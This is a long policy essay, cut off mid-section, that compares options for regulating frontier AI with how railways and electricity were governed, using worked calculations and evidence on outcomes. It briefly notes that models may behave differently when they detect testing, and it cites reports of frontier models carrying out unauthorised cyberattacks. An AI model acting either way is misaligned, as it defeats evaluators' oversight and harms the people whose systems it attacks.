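# Policy options for reining in AI, compared with how railways, electricity and cars were governed

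## What are the options for reining in AI, and how can history test them?

Governments are deciding how to control the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The proposals include licences, taxes, help for people who lose their jobs, price and service rules like those for electricity companies, and new public bodies to monitor the industry. Legislatures in Britain and the United States tried versions of most of these ideas on railways, then on electricity companies, then on carmakers. There are records of what those governments did and, in some cases, measurements of what happened next.

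### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developers make these models by deep learning. They feed a very large number of examples to a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. This requires large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

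"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers usually set a threshold based on computing power or the size of the developer. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses both. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and most of its duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that five to eight companies meet these thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

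Both thresholds are rough. The bill's backers raised the revenue figure from $100 million to meet opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Training computation is only loosely related to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A limit on training computation does not count that extra computing power. Some developers, including several in China, also publish their models' weights (the learned connection strengths), so anyone can download and run the models, and nobody can recall them once they are published.

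### The harms at issue

Misuse is the best-documented danger. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, and state-linked groups also use it in cyberattacks. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that takes actions with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Accidents are another danger. Models invent facts and write faulty code, and people have less time to step in when an agent makes the mistake.

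Loss of control is a separate matter. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for it, but their evidence stopped in December 2025. A year later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described frontier models that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. An intrusion that engineers can detect and stop does not meet this definition, but it still involves a model acting on other people's computers without anyone's authorisation.

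Public fear about AI and jobs goes well beyond the effects measured so far. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey in which 84% of voters said that AI threatens American workers. The early data in Bengio and colleagues' assessment showed no effect on total employment, though there were signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others expect widespread automation to reduce both employment and wages.

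Critics worry about concentrated wealth and power even when AI models work as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's draft share prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. Schneier and Sanders add that AI companies and their supporters put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections. Money on that scale may weaken any rules that legislatures pass.

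The local harms of data centres are more ordinary and visible to voters. Residents complain of higher electricity bills, pollution and strain on water supplies. Towns bargain with developers far richer than they are, and the developers do not always keep to the terms. Schneier and Sanders cite a British project whose developer secured more than £200 million in public guarantees and then backed away from its promises on renewable energy.

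### The tools

Six families of tool dominate the debate.

| Tool | What it does | Harm it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Forbids an activity or product until a public authority approves it | Accidents, misuse, loss of control |
| Taxation | Takes a share of profits or wealth, or a charge on each unit sold | Concentrated wealth; job loss, if the money goes to workers |
| Worker programmes | Provide income, retraining or a say in how employers use machines | Job loss |
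| Oversight bodies | Give expert staff the task of watching an industry | Accidents, misuse, loss of control |
| Utility rules | Oblige an essential private service to serve all comers on fair terms, often at controlled prices | Concentrated power; local costs |
| Liability | Makes a company pay for harm that its product causes | Accidents and misuse |

A licence for an AI model would normally depend on pre-release evaluation, which tests the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer makes it available. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does the government's testing. An external auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety claims; some bills use the term "independent verification organisation". A known weakness of testing is that models can increasingly distinguish tests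 from real use and may behave differently in each.

A regulatory commission is a standing public body that sets or enforces the rules for one industry and has its own expert staff. Commissions are prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The usual explanation is that the firms follow every decision closely and hold most of the information, while the public does neither.

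Public utility regulation is the body of law behind the table's "utility rules". It often comes with cost-of-service pricing, under which a firm may charge enough to recover its costs plus an allowed return on its capital:

permitted revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

A company with yearly costs of $100 million and capital of $500 million, allowed a return of 8% on that capital, could collect $140 million a year from its customers. The formula restrains prices, but the company's profit grows with its capital, so it has a reason to build more than it needs.

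An excise tax is a tax on each unit of a particular good or service. For AI, the unit would likely be the token, a piece of text or other data that a language model reads or writes, because developers usually bill by the token already. The revenue might go to displaced workers, people who lose a job because the work has moved, ended or passed to a machine. Finally, preemption means that national law overrides state or local law. It matters to every tool in the table because Congress could use it to cancel rules that states have already made.

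Liability has long been hard to apply to software, though it seems the simplest tool because courts already exist to apply it. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (Michael Frank, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2023) found that private contracts and out-of-court settlements decide many software disputes. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, in the first American case of its kind, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but not the company.

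The table does not include public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to acquire shares in AI companies, which would spread their profits without necessarily changing how they build or test anything. Most of the tools likewise address some harms but not others. A tax on tokens would not stop a model from breaking into a hospital's network, and even a flawless safety licence would not change who owns the industry. So a historical precedent is evidence only about the harm it addressed.

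### Where the United States stands

As of December 2026 the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, only a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September and some state laws, such as California's. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in the two chambers in September. Any that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. President Trump prefers light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that legislation will have to survive his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if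 all of them vote. According to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), Democrats are likely to hold no more than 56 Senate seats, so a bill that the president opposes would need at least eleven Republican votes there. Those votes would be hard to get, although 61% of Republican voters in the October survey wanted stricter regulation of AI.

### Five questions for each precedent

Writers can find a historical example to support almost any conclusion. Someone who wants licensing or dislikes commissions can easily find a railway example that supports their view. Asking the same questions about every precedent makes it harder to choose examples selectively.

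1. What harm prompted action? A law that follows a disaster tends to fit that disaster, and it may do little about slower or less visible damage.
2. Who acted? It could be a town, a state, a national legislature or a court, or else insurers or the companies themselves.
3. With what tool? Titles mislead here. A "commission" with power to set prices and a "commission" that can only publish reports are different instruments.
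4. How long did it take? The useful interval runs from the first clear evidence of harm to a rule that somebody could enforce.
5. What changed, by measurement? Deaths, prices, wages and bills count. The number of firms that joined a scheme does not.

The question about time relates to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but they leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Past delays help to show what harm waiting caused.

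Membership numbers can be a misleading measure of a policy's success. CSIS gives an example from cybersecurity, where the US government set up a programme for companies to share information about threats. Many businesses signed up, but an inspector general's report in 2020 found that few of them had shared anything useful, so the programme came close to failing at its purpose.

### Why a fall in harm may not be the law's doing

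The hardest part of the test is showing that a law changed the outcome. Suppose a machine kills 120 people one year, 110 the next and 100 the year after that. The legislature then passes a safety law, and deaths fall to 90 and then 80 over the next two years. Deaths have fallen by a fifth since the law, but only at the same rate of ten a year as before it. Engineers may have been improving the machine, users may have been growing used to it, or doctors may have been getting better at saving the injured.

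Other errors are easier to miss. Legislatures often act after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a more typical one anyway. A law that makes companies report incidents can raise the recorded number while the true number falls. Totals also mislead when use is growing quickly, because deaths can rise even as the risk per hour of use falls. A rate is usually the better measure in that case.

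The main remedy is to find somebody whom the law did not touch. Imagine two states with 100 deaths each. One passes the law and its deaths fall to 80; the other does nothing and its deaths fall to 88. The estimate of the law's effect is the change in the first state minus the change in the second:

(80 − 100) − (88 − 100) = −20 + 12 = −8

Researchers credit the law with saving eight lives a year, since the other twelve would probably have been saved without it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that deaths in the two states would have followed the same trend if neither had passed a law. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the states in the years before the law.

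Researchers can also compare the dates on which places adopted a rule. If ten states adopt it in ten different years, and harm drops in each state soon after adoption, a single national cause is unlikely. A national law that takes effect everywhere at once gives researchers much less to compare. Many laws apply only to firms above a certain size, so another option is to compare firms just over the threshold with firms just under it, which should otherwise be similar. Sometimes it is useful to compare different kinds of harm. If a law requires a part that protects people from one kind of injury, that injury should fall faster than injuries the part cannot prevent.

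All of these methods will be harder to use on AI than on older machines. A developer generally offers the same model across the whole country, so a Californian rule that changes its conduct may change it in Texas too. Comparing the two states would then show no effect even if the rule had worked well. Companies below SB 53's revenue threshold could in principle serve as a comparison group, but with five to eight companies above it, the peculiarities of one firm could hide any effect of the law.

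The worst harms are also rare, so a period without one is weak evidence that a law works. If a type of catastrophe happens on average once every twenty years, the chance of a decade without one is about 61%, even if the law has no effect.

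## How were railways brought under public control, and what did it achieve?

The two lasting complaints about railways were that companies charged some customers unfairly and that trains killed passengers and workers. Both complaints grew with the network. Track in the United States grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a legal history of how American government has coped with new technology. Legislatures mostly dealt with prices and safety in separate laws, and the safety laws have the better record.

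### Why captive towns paid more

A railway has to pay for its track and stations however little it carries, while one more carload costs it little. Suppose a line runs from a large city to a port, with a farm town part of the way along. Track and stations cost $30,000 a year. Carrying a carload to the port costs a further $20 from the city, or $15 from the town. A rival line also joins the city to the port and charges $25, so the first company cannot charge more than that in the city. The town has no other line. Its farmers could send grain by wagon and barge for $50 a carload, so the company can charge them almost $50. If the city ships 2,000 carloads a year and the town 1,000, the company's profit is:

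2,000 × ($25 − $20) + 1,000 × ($50 − $15) − $30,000 = $15,000

The farmers paid twice as much as the city's merchants for a shorter trip. They had good reason to be angry, but the company could partly defend the difference, because it would lose $10,000 a year if it charged the town $25 as well. At $35 it would break even. A fair price for the town was therefore somewhat above $35, but an outsider could work that out only from the company's books.

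Real prices followed the same pattern. The record in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, an 1886 Supreme Court case, shows that a company charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. It charged $65 for the same weight from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer to New York.

*The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) explains why farmers struggled to escape such prices. The big Midwestern cities had several railways and could also ship by barge on the Great Lakes and the Mississippi, but most rural places had a single line and no waterway. Many towns had paid subsidies to attract that line. Some states had written price ceilings into railway charters in the 1850s, but costs then fell so far that the ceilings no longer limited what railways charged. Farmers could at first sue in their county courthouse, but from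 1863 Congress and the Supreme Court moved most of these cases to federal courts, which were usually further away and less sympathetic.

### Britain: inspectors first, powers later

Parliament set up the Railway Inspectorate in 1840 as part of the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department. The inspectors could examine a line and report on it, but at first they could not make a company change anything. A law of 1842 let the Board postpone the opening of an unsafe new line. In 1844 William Gladstone, then President of the Board, brought in an Act that required the companies it covered to run at least one train a day in each direction, with covered carriages and a fare of no more than a penny a mile. The Act also let the government buy new lines after 21 years, but no government used this power.

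For decades, the Board relied on persuasion to influence how companies ran their trains. In August 1877 it sent them a circular urging them to adopt continuous automatic brakes. A continuous brake acts on every carriage, and an automatic one comes on by itself if the train breaks apart. Over the next twelve years, inspectors repeated the advice in their reports on many hundreds of accidents. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 18% of the rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous brake in June 1889, and another 22% had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. On Scottish lines, 40% had no continuous brake.

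On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying mostly schoolchildren stalled on a steep bank near Armagh, in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom. The crew divided the train so the engine could take the front part up first. The company's brake worked only when the driver applied it, and it could not hold carriages detached from the engine. The rear carriages ran back into the train behind. One register, *Details of the Railway Fatal Accident*, lists 78 dead, and other accounts give 80. Hansard records that a month later an MP put it to the government that the company worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system, which keeps two trains from being on the same stretch of track.

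The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August 1889, 79 days after the collision. Its first section, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board order any company to adopt the block system, to interlock its points and signals, and to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that both the driver and the guards could apply. Interlocking mechanically prevents a signal from clearing a train onto a conflicting route. The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* describes the Act as a watershed, because the companies had until then persuaded governments to let them regulate their own operations.

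Parliament could move so quickly because the Board already had a specification from 1877, and about 60% of English stock met it. The effect on deaths is harder to measure because the Act applied to the whole country at once. Death rates among British guards, brakemen and shunters roughly halved between 1889 and 1901, but the brake rule covered passenger trains, and much of the danger to these workers came from freight.

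### Massachusetts and the Granger states

Massachusetts created a railway commission with a specialist staff in 1869. It could investigate, publish and recommend, but it relied on public opinion to persuade companies to act. Its best-known member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., thought that no general law could fit every detail of a railway system. In August 1871, an express ran into a standing train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. The company was liable for negligence, but according to Caputo, investigators found that it had broken no existing law.

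Publicity probably worked best against train wrecks, because newspapers reported them in detail and passengers could refuse to travel. It did much less for workers, who died one at a time in freight yards. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, found that most early state commissions were meant to improve safety but had few powers and rarely had much influence on working conditions.

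Farmers in the Midwest wanted commissions that could set prices. Their main organisation was the Patrons of Husbandry, or the Grange, which began as a social and educational society. Illinois wrote railway regulation into its constitution in 1870 and created a commission in 1871. In 1873 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed "Granger laws", which typically capped fares and freight rates and limited the gap between short-haul and long-haul prices.

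Most of these laws did not last. Minnesota gave a board the power to set maximum rates in 1874, but a year later it replaced the board with a single commissioner who could only inspect the companies' books and report to the governor. Wisconsin repealed its law in 1876. Kanazawa and Noll point out that the laws rose and fell with the Grange. Iowa had 806 local granges per 100,000 farm people in September 1874 and 382 by July 1876. The law survived in Illinois, where regulation was overwhelmingly popular.

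The companies had warned that price control would seize their investors' property and stop new construction. Voters took the warning seriously, and in the Illinois referendum of 1870 support for regulation was significantly weaker in counties that still had no railway. But the companies' forecast was wrong in Illinois, which kept its law. Kanazawa and Noll found no sign that regulation held back railway investment there once it was in force. They studied only one state, during a boom, and harsher controls might have had a different effect.

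Maggor (2024), in *Escaping the Periphery*, argues that Western states used rate regulation to move freight prices away from market levels, so that their own towns could build factories instead of only shipping out grain and ore. The states' intentions are well documented, since canal commissioners had openly used tolls the same way in the 1840s. It is less certain how much of the region's industry came from the rates, because population and local demand were also growing.

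In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court ruled that a state may regulate private property "clothed with a public interest", and it upheld the states' railway laws in companion cases. Nine years later, the Court took back much of that power in *Wabash*. The Gilman shippers' freight had crossed state lines, and the Court ruled that only Congress could regulate such a journey, even the part inside Illinois. States could still regulate trips that began and ended within their borders, but much of the grain trade ran to the East Coast, and nobody now regulated that traffic.

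### The Interstate Commerce Commission and its missing powers

Congress filled the gap within months. The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 required rates to be "reasonable and just". It barred a railway from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". It also made companies publish their rates and banned pooling, in which rival lines shared traffic or revenue to keep prices up. To enforce these rules, it created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first modern federal regulatory agency. The ICC had five members with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for cause. Congress could not safely copy that protection today, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that had allowed it for expert agencies.

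The commission could call witnesses, inspect the companies' books and require uniform reports. It assumed it could also set rates, since it had to decide which ones were reasonable. In 1897, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the commission that power. The commission could strike down an unreasonable rate but could not set its replacement, so a company could substitute a rate almost as high.

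Later the same year, in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co.*, the Court removed most of the ICC's remaining power. The ban on charging more for a short haul than a long one applied only in "similar circumstances", and the Court treated a city with rival lines and a town with one as being in different circumstances. The ban therefore no longer covered the situation that had led to it. The Court also let judges re-examine the commission's findings of fact. The historian Thomas McCraw, quoted by Caputo, wrote that these defeats left the ICC "a mere collector of data".

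Congress fixed the Interstate Commerce Commission in stages and then kept expanding it. *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures* (Wilson, 2019), a critical history by a member of the Federal Trade Commission, covers most of these steps.

| Year | Step | Effect on public power over rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | Commission can investigate, demand reports and challenge unreasonable rates |
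| 1897 | Two Supreme Court rulings | No power to set rates; short-haul rule nearly void; courts may reopen the facts |
| 1903 | Elkins Act | Ban on secret rebates to large customers |
| 1906 | Hepburn Act | Express power to set maximum rates; railways may not carry most goods that they produce themselves |
| 1910 | Mann-Elkins Act | Power to suspend a new rate during an investigation; short-haul rule returns without the loophole |
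| 1920 | Transportation Act | Power to set minimum rates and to permit pooling |
| 1935 | Motor Carrier Act | Control extends to trucking |

Without the power to suspend rates, the ICC could not stop a company from collecting a disputed price for as long as the case lasted. In 1910 the Supreme Court also said that courts should not second-guess the wisdom of the ICC's orders, and from then on judges mostly checked whether it had followed fair procedure and had evidence for its findings. The ICC had gained a clear power to set prices only after 19 years, and the means to make that power effective after 23.

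### Who gained from the 1887 Act?

The traditional account is that Congress acted to protect farmers and other captive customers. In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railways themselves had wanted federal regulation. Their private agreements to keep prices high kept collapsing, because each member could win traffic by secretly offering discounts, and a federal agency might enforce the agreements for them. After 1887 short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose moderately, which gives both accounts some support.

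Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, showed how one rule could help both captive customers and railways. In the earlier example, the company must now charge the town no more than the city. A price of $25 for both would mean a loss. If it raises the city price alone, its customers move to the rival. But the rival has captive towns of its own and is under the same rule, so it also has a reason to charge more in the city. Suppose that both lines settle at $35 and the first company's city traffic falls to 1,700 carloads:

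1,700 × ($35 − $20) + 1,000 × ($35 − $15) − $30,000 = $15,500

The farmers save $15 a carload, the city's merchants pay $10 more, and the company earns slightly more than before. This can happen without a secret agreement between the lines, but it depends on how hard they compete in the city. If each line assumes it can't influence the city price, that price stays at $25 and the company bears the whole cost of the rule.

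Gilligan and colleagues used monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 to measure how far returns departed from their usual pattern in two periods: around the *Wabash* ruling, which made a federal law likely, and in the spring of 1887, when the new commission signalled that it would apply the short-haul rule strictly. Over the two periods together, coal companies, which were major short-haul customers, gained 15.8%, and the five groups of railways gained between 2.3% and 13.1%. The larger railway gains went to lines with more monopoly territory. This does not fit Kolko's theory, which implies that railways whose private agreements had kept failing should have gained most from federal enforcement.

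The evidence has weaknesses. Share prices reflect what investors expected, and the study compared only five groups of railways. *Wabash* also freed the companies from state rules on interstate freight, which could have raised their share prices whatever Congress did next. In a later version, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) reported that the commission's early interpretations of the short-haul rule had cut some of the railways' gains, which does not fit the idea that the rule was an important source of profit. Their companion article, *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), concludes that Congress gave something to some railways and to short-haul customers.

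The Act also counts against Kolko's stronger claim, because it banned pooling, the railways' main way of keeping prices up. Congress did not let the ICC approve pools until 1920. If the ICC did fall to regulatory capture, most of the legal tools for it came in the second generation.

### Couplers, brakes and workers' lives

American railway work was very dangerous. To join two freight cars, a man stood between them and guided a metal link into place as they came together. To slow a train, men climbed along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history for the Federal Railroad Administration, reports that one trainman in nine was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died. Foremen often judged a man's experience by how many fingers he had lost. Injuries cost the companies little, because courts usually rejected a claim if the worker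 had known the risk. Surveys from about 1900 found that families received money after only about half of fatal accidents.

By about 1887 George Westinghouse had already adapted his air brake to long freight trains, and Ely Janney had developed a coupler that locked on contact. Railways began fitting both in 1888, because the devices also raised productivity. But freight cars constantly passed from one railway to another, and an automatic coupler was of limited use if the next car had a different kind. States had also passed conflicting safety laws, so some in the industry came to favour one national standard.

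The ICC helped by publishing accident statistics, a power that no court had taken away. The first, published in 1889 and 1890, proved in Aldrich's account how dangerous coupling and braking were. The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required automatic couplers on all cars in interstate traffic, and enough power brakes for the driver to control the train. Each violation carried a $100 fine, and if an injured worker sued over illegal equipment, the company could not argue that he had accepted the risk. The deadline was the start of 1898, but the ICC extended it to August 1900.

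The rates below come from dividing McDonald's counts of coupling casualties by the number of trainmen at work.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed in coupling | Killed per 1,000 | Injured in coupling | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 1.73 | 8,753 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 1.13 | 5,539 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 1.01 | 5,055 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 0.78 | 2,377 | 11.4 |
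| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 1.06 | 3,506 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 0.70 | 3,116 | 11.1 |

The table only partly supports McdonaId's claim that the laws had a "rapid and dramatic" effect. The biggest one-year fall in deaths came in 1894, long before anyone had to comply, when a depression had cut traffic. The injury rate is better evidence. It stayed near 30 per 1,000 from 1897 to 1899, then fell by more than half in two years, just as the final deadline passed. Deaths rose again for a while after 1901, when traffic was heavy, and a trade journal suggested at the time that companies may also have begun to report accidents more fully.

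Aldrich's death rates for American trainmen strengthen the case, because they show that something was protecting men specifically from coupling and braking accidents, the two dangers that the equipment addressed. Between 1895 and 1901, the combined death rate from these two causes fell from 3.64 to 2.81 per 1,000, while the rate from all other causes rose from 2.81 to 4.54 as business recovered.

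The American law did not apply to British trainmen, so they provide a rough comparison group. Their death rate in coupling fell by 0.09 per 1,000 over the same six years, while the American rate fell by 0.42. The difference of 0.33 amounts to about 69 lives a year among the American trainmen of 1901. This is an estimate of the lives saved by the equipment. The law accounts for fewer, because companies were already installing the devices, but the timing of the drop in injuries suggests that the deadline sped up installation considerably.

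Congress passed many more equipment rules after 1900. Aldrich judges that most of them did modest good but their combined effect was small, because couplers and brakes had already dealt with the largest risks. He thinks a 1908 law that made it easier for railway workers to sue mattered more. The cost to a company of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000, and death rates among railway employees fell steadily after 1910.

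### How price control ended

By the 1930s trucks were competing with trains for freight, and the monopoly that had justified price control was weakening. Congress responded with a law, which the railways had lobbied for, that put trucks under the ICC as well. New trucking firms needed a certificate from the commission to cross state lines and found it extremely hard to get one (Boehm 2024, *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation*).

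The commission now sometimes stopped prices from falling. The Southern Railway developed a large grain car, called Big John, and asked to cut its rates by 60%. The ICC refused because the new rate would hurt barge companies, and approved a cut of 53.5% instead. The railway eventually won, but Wilson notes that its customers had by then paid the higher price for four years.

The Staggers Act of 1980 let railways set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995 and passed its remaining duties to a smaller board, which can still review rates where a customer has no real alternative to one railway. Research that Wilson cites found that prices for most commodities rose at first, but by 1988 were lower in most categories and higher in none. Boehm reports an industry estimate that average rates, adjusted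 for inflation, have fallen by 40% in forty years.

Those are before-and-after figures, so they may also reflect changes in fuel prices, computers and the growth of long coal trains over the same period. A 1989 Federal Trade Commission study of trucking, which had a comparison group, found that rates in deregulated markets were about 40% lower than on an equivalent route in Texas, where the state still controlled prices. The study covers a different industry and a state regulator, but it suggests that this style of control kept prices up.

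Railway finances recovered too. In *Slow Train Coming*, a free-market account, Scribner (2013) blames regulation for bringing the industry close to ruin by the 1970s, although publicly funded highways had also taken much of its traffic. After 1980 the companies dropped unprofitable routes, cut labour costs and invested more in the track they kept. Train accidents per mile fell by more than half between 1980 and 2000. Accidents had peaked in the late 1970s, so the Act cannot explain the whole fall, but freer prices did not make the railways more dangerous. Federal safety rules stayed in force throughout. Some freight customers, mostly those with only one railway within reach, have since asked for tighter price control again.

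### Why the safety laws did better

Reporting and equipment rules were easier for officials to enforce than price controls. An inspector can see whether a railway car has an automatic coupler, and the rule will still make sense the following year. A reasonable rate depends on costs, traffic and competitors, which all change and which the company knows more about than the regulator does. Price control brought some relief after 1887 to towns dependent on a single railway. But the law didn't require Congress to check whether those towns were still dependent, and the ICC was still setting rates more than forty years after trucks had begun to give many of them an alternative.

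Even the successful rules came late. Britain recommended automatic brakes twelve years before it gained the power to require them. In the United States, the Safety Appliance Act came 22 years after the first call in the Senate for an inquiry into railway deaths, and companies did not have to comply in full for another seven years. In both countries, some trains had the safety equipment for years while people died on trains without it. The White House accord on AI, like the British circular of 1877, is not legally binding.

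## How was electricity regulated, and could AI be run as a public utility?

Like the railways, electricity killed people, and its suppliers tended towards monopoly. Insurers and engineers did much of the early work on safety. American states regulated prices and service, and people who propose running AI as a public utility usually have this system in mind.

### Overhead wires and the insurers' code

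In the 1880s, telegraph, telephone and lighting companies all hung their wires over New York's streets. Street lamps ran on high-voltage current, so a loose telegraph wire that touched a lighting wire could kill anyone who handled it. An 1884 state law required the companies to bury their wires, but they missed the deadline and fought enforcement in court. In October 1889, John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, touched a live wire above a busy Manhattan street and died in front of a crowd. The city won its court case two months later and began to cut the wires down. Most of its electric lighting was off for a time, and New Yorkers used gas and candles for light at the start of 1890.

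Businesses tried to use the deaths against their competitors. Thomas Edison's company sold low-voltage direct current, and Edison campaigned for a ban on the alternating current that his rivals used, although high voltage is dangerous with either kind of current. He also opposed burying the wires. Gas companies encouraged the panic, even though gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones. Neither Edison nor the gas companies got the law they wanted.

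Fire was the other danger, and insurers had to pay for the damage. New York's insurers published wiring rules in 1881, and a British engineering society followed in 1882. By 1895 Americans were using five wiring codes. Engineers, insurers and manufacturers merged them into the National Electrical Code in 1897. Meanwhile William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, had used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory in Chicago. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which published its first list of approved devices in 1898.

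The code had no legal force at first, but insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed it. Suppose a $50,000 warehouse has a 1% chance of burning down each year. The insurer would pay out $500 a year on average. If approved wiring cuts the risk to 0.6%, the average payout falls to $300. An owner who gets the whole $200 saving as a lower premium recovers the cost of $1,000 of rewiring in five years. Cities and states later wrote the code into law, which extended it to owners who had no insurance or did not care about the discount.

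It is hard to say how many fires the code prevented, because wiring was spreading quickly and buildings with approved wiring also tended to be newer. The insurers paid for fire damage but not for linemen's deaths, so their rules dealt mainly with fire.

### Britain's buy-back clause

Britain began regulating the electricity business when the industry barely existed. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let companies apply to the Board of Trade for the right to lay cables under the streets. After 21 years, the local authority could force the company to sell at the current value of its land and equipment, with nothing added for future profits. Gladstone's railway Act had included a similar option, which no government used. The threat to electricity companies was more believable because many towns already ran their own gasworks.

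A rough calculation shows why investors objected. Suppose a power station costs £100,000 and earns £7,000 a year after repairs. The town will pay £20,000 for the old equipment when it takes over, and investors could earn 5% elsewhere, so they discount future income at that rate. The station's income and final sale are then worth this much to them at the outset:

21 years: £90,000 + £7,000 = £97,000

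42 years: £122,000 + £3,000 = £125,000

The station loses money under the first rule and makes a good profit under the second. Companies obtained dozens of orders under the 1882 Act but built very little. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and construction increased.

People in the industry at the time blamed the 21-year clause for Britain's slow start with electricity. But a speculative boom in electrical shares had collapsed in 1882 and 1883, and British gas was cheap. Early stations could serve only a small area, and by 1888 engineers had better ways to send power further. The Act applied across the country, so we can't compare British regions with and without the clause. The clause probably deterred some projects, but we can't separate its effect from that of better equipment by looking at when the industry recovered.

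The system's local scale did longer-lasting damage. Around the time of the First World War, Greater London had about 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a national grid, which private companies and town councils had not managed to do.

### The American bargain

American cities first regulated electricity through franchises, fixed-term contracts that let companies use the streets. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, explain why these stopped working. Direct current lost so much voltage over distance that each station served only a small area, which a city government could regulate. Alternating current allowed one large station to supply many towns, and by 1917 an efficient plant could serve about a third of an average state's population. City franchises were also notoriously corrupt. Some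 officials threatened to let in a competitor unless the existing company paid a bribe, and a company that had already invested in its plant could not easily leave.

Massachusetts began state regulation in 1887. The Cato Institute dates the main change to 1907, when Wisconsin and New York set up powerful commissions, although New York already had a weaker one from 1905. Another 22 states followed between 1911 and 1915. Wisconsin's commission, which other states copied, could set prices, control the building of new capacity and supervise utilities' share and bond issues. New suppliers also needed a certificate from it to enter the market.

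Electricity companies accepted a duty to serve everyone in their area at controlled prices in return for protection from competitors. Many in the industry welcomed the deal. Samuel Insull, who had worked for Edison and ran Chicago's main electricity company, wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted". According to Phenomenal World (2026), he wanted to stop cities from taking over the companies.

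Commissions set prices with the cost-of-service formula, which in full also includes depreciation and taxes:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital)

Depreciation is the part of the equipment's cost charged to customers each year as it wears out. Capital is what the company has invested, less the depreciation already charged. Take a company with operating costs of $60 million, depreciation of $20 million, taxes of $10 million, capital of $500 million and an allowed return of 8%:

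$60m + $20m + $10m + (8% × $500m) = $130m

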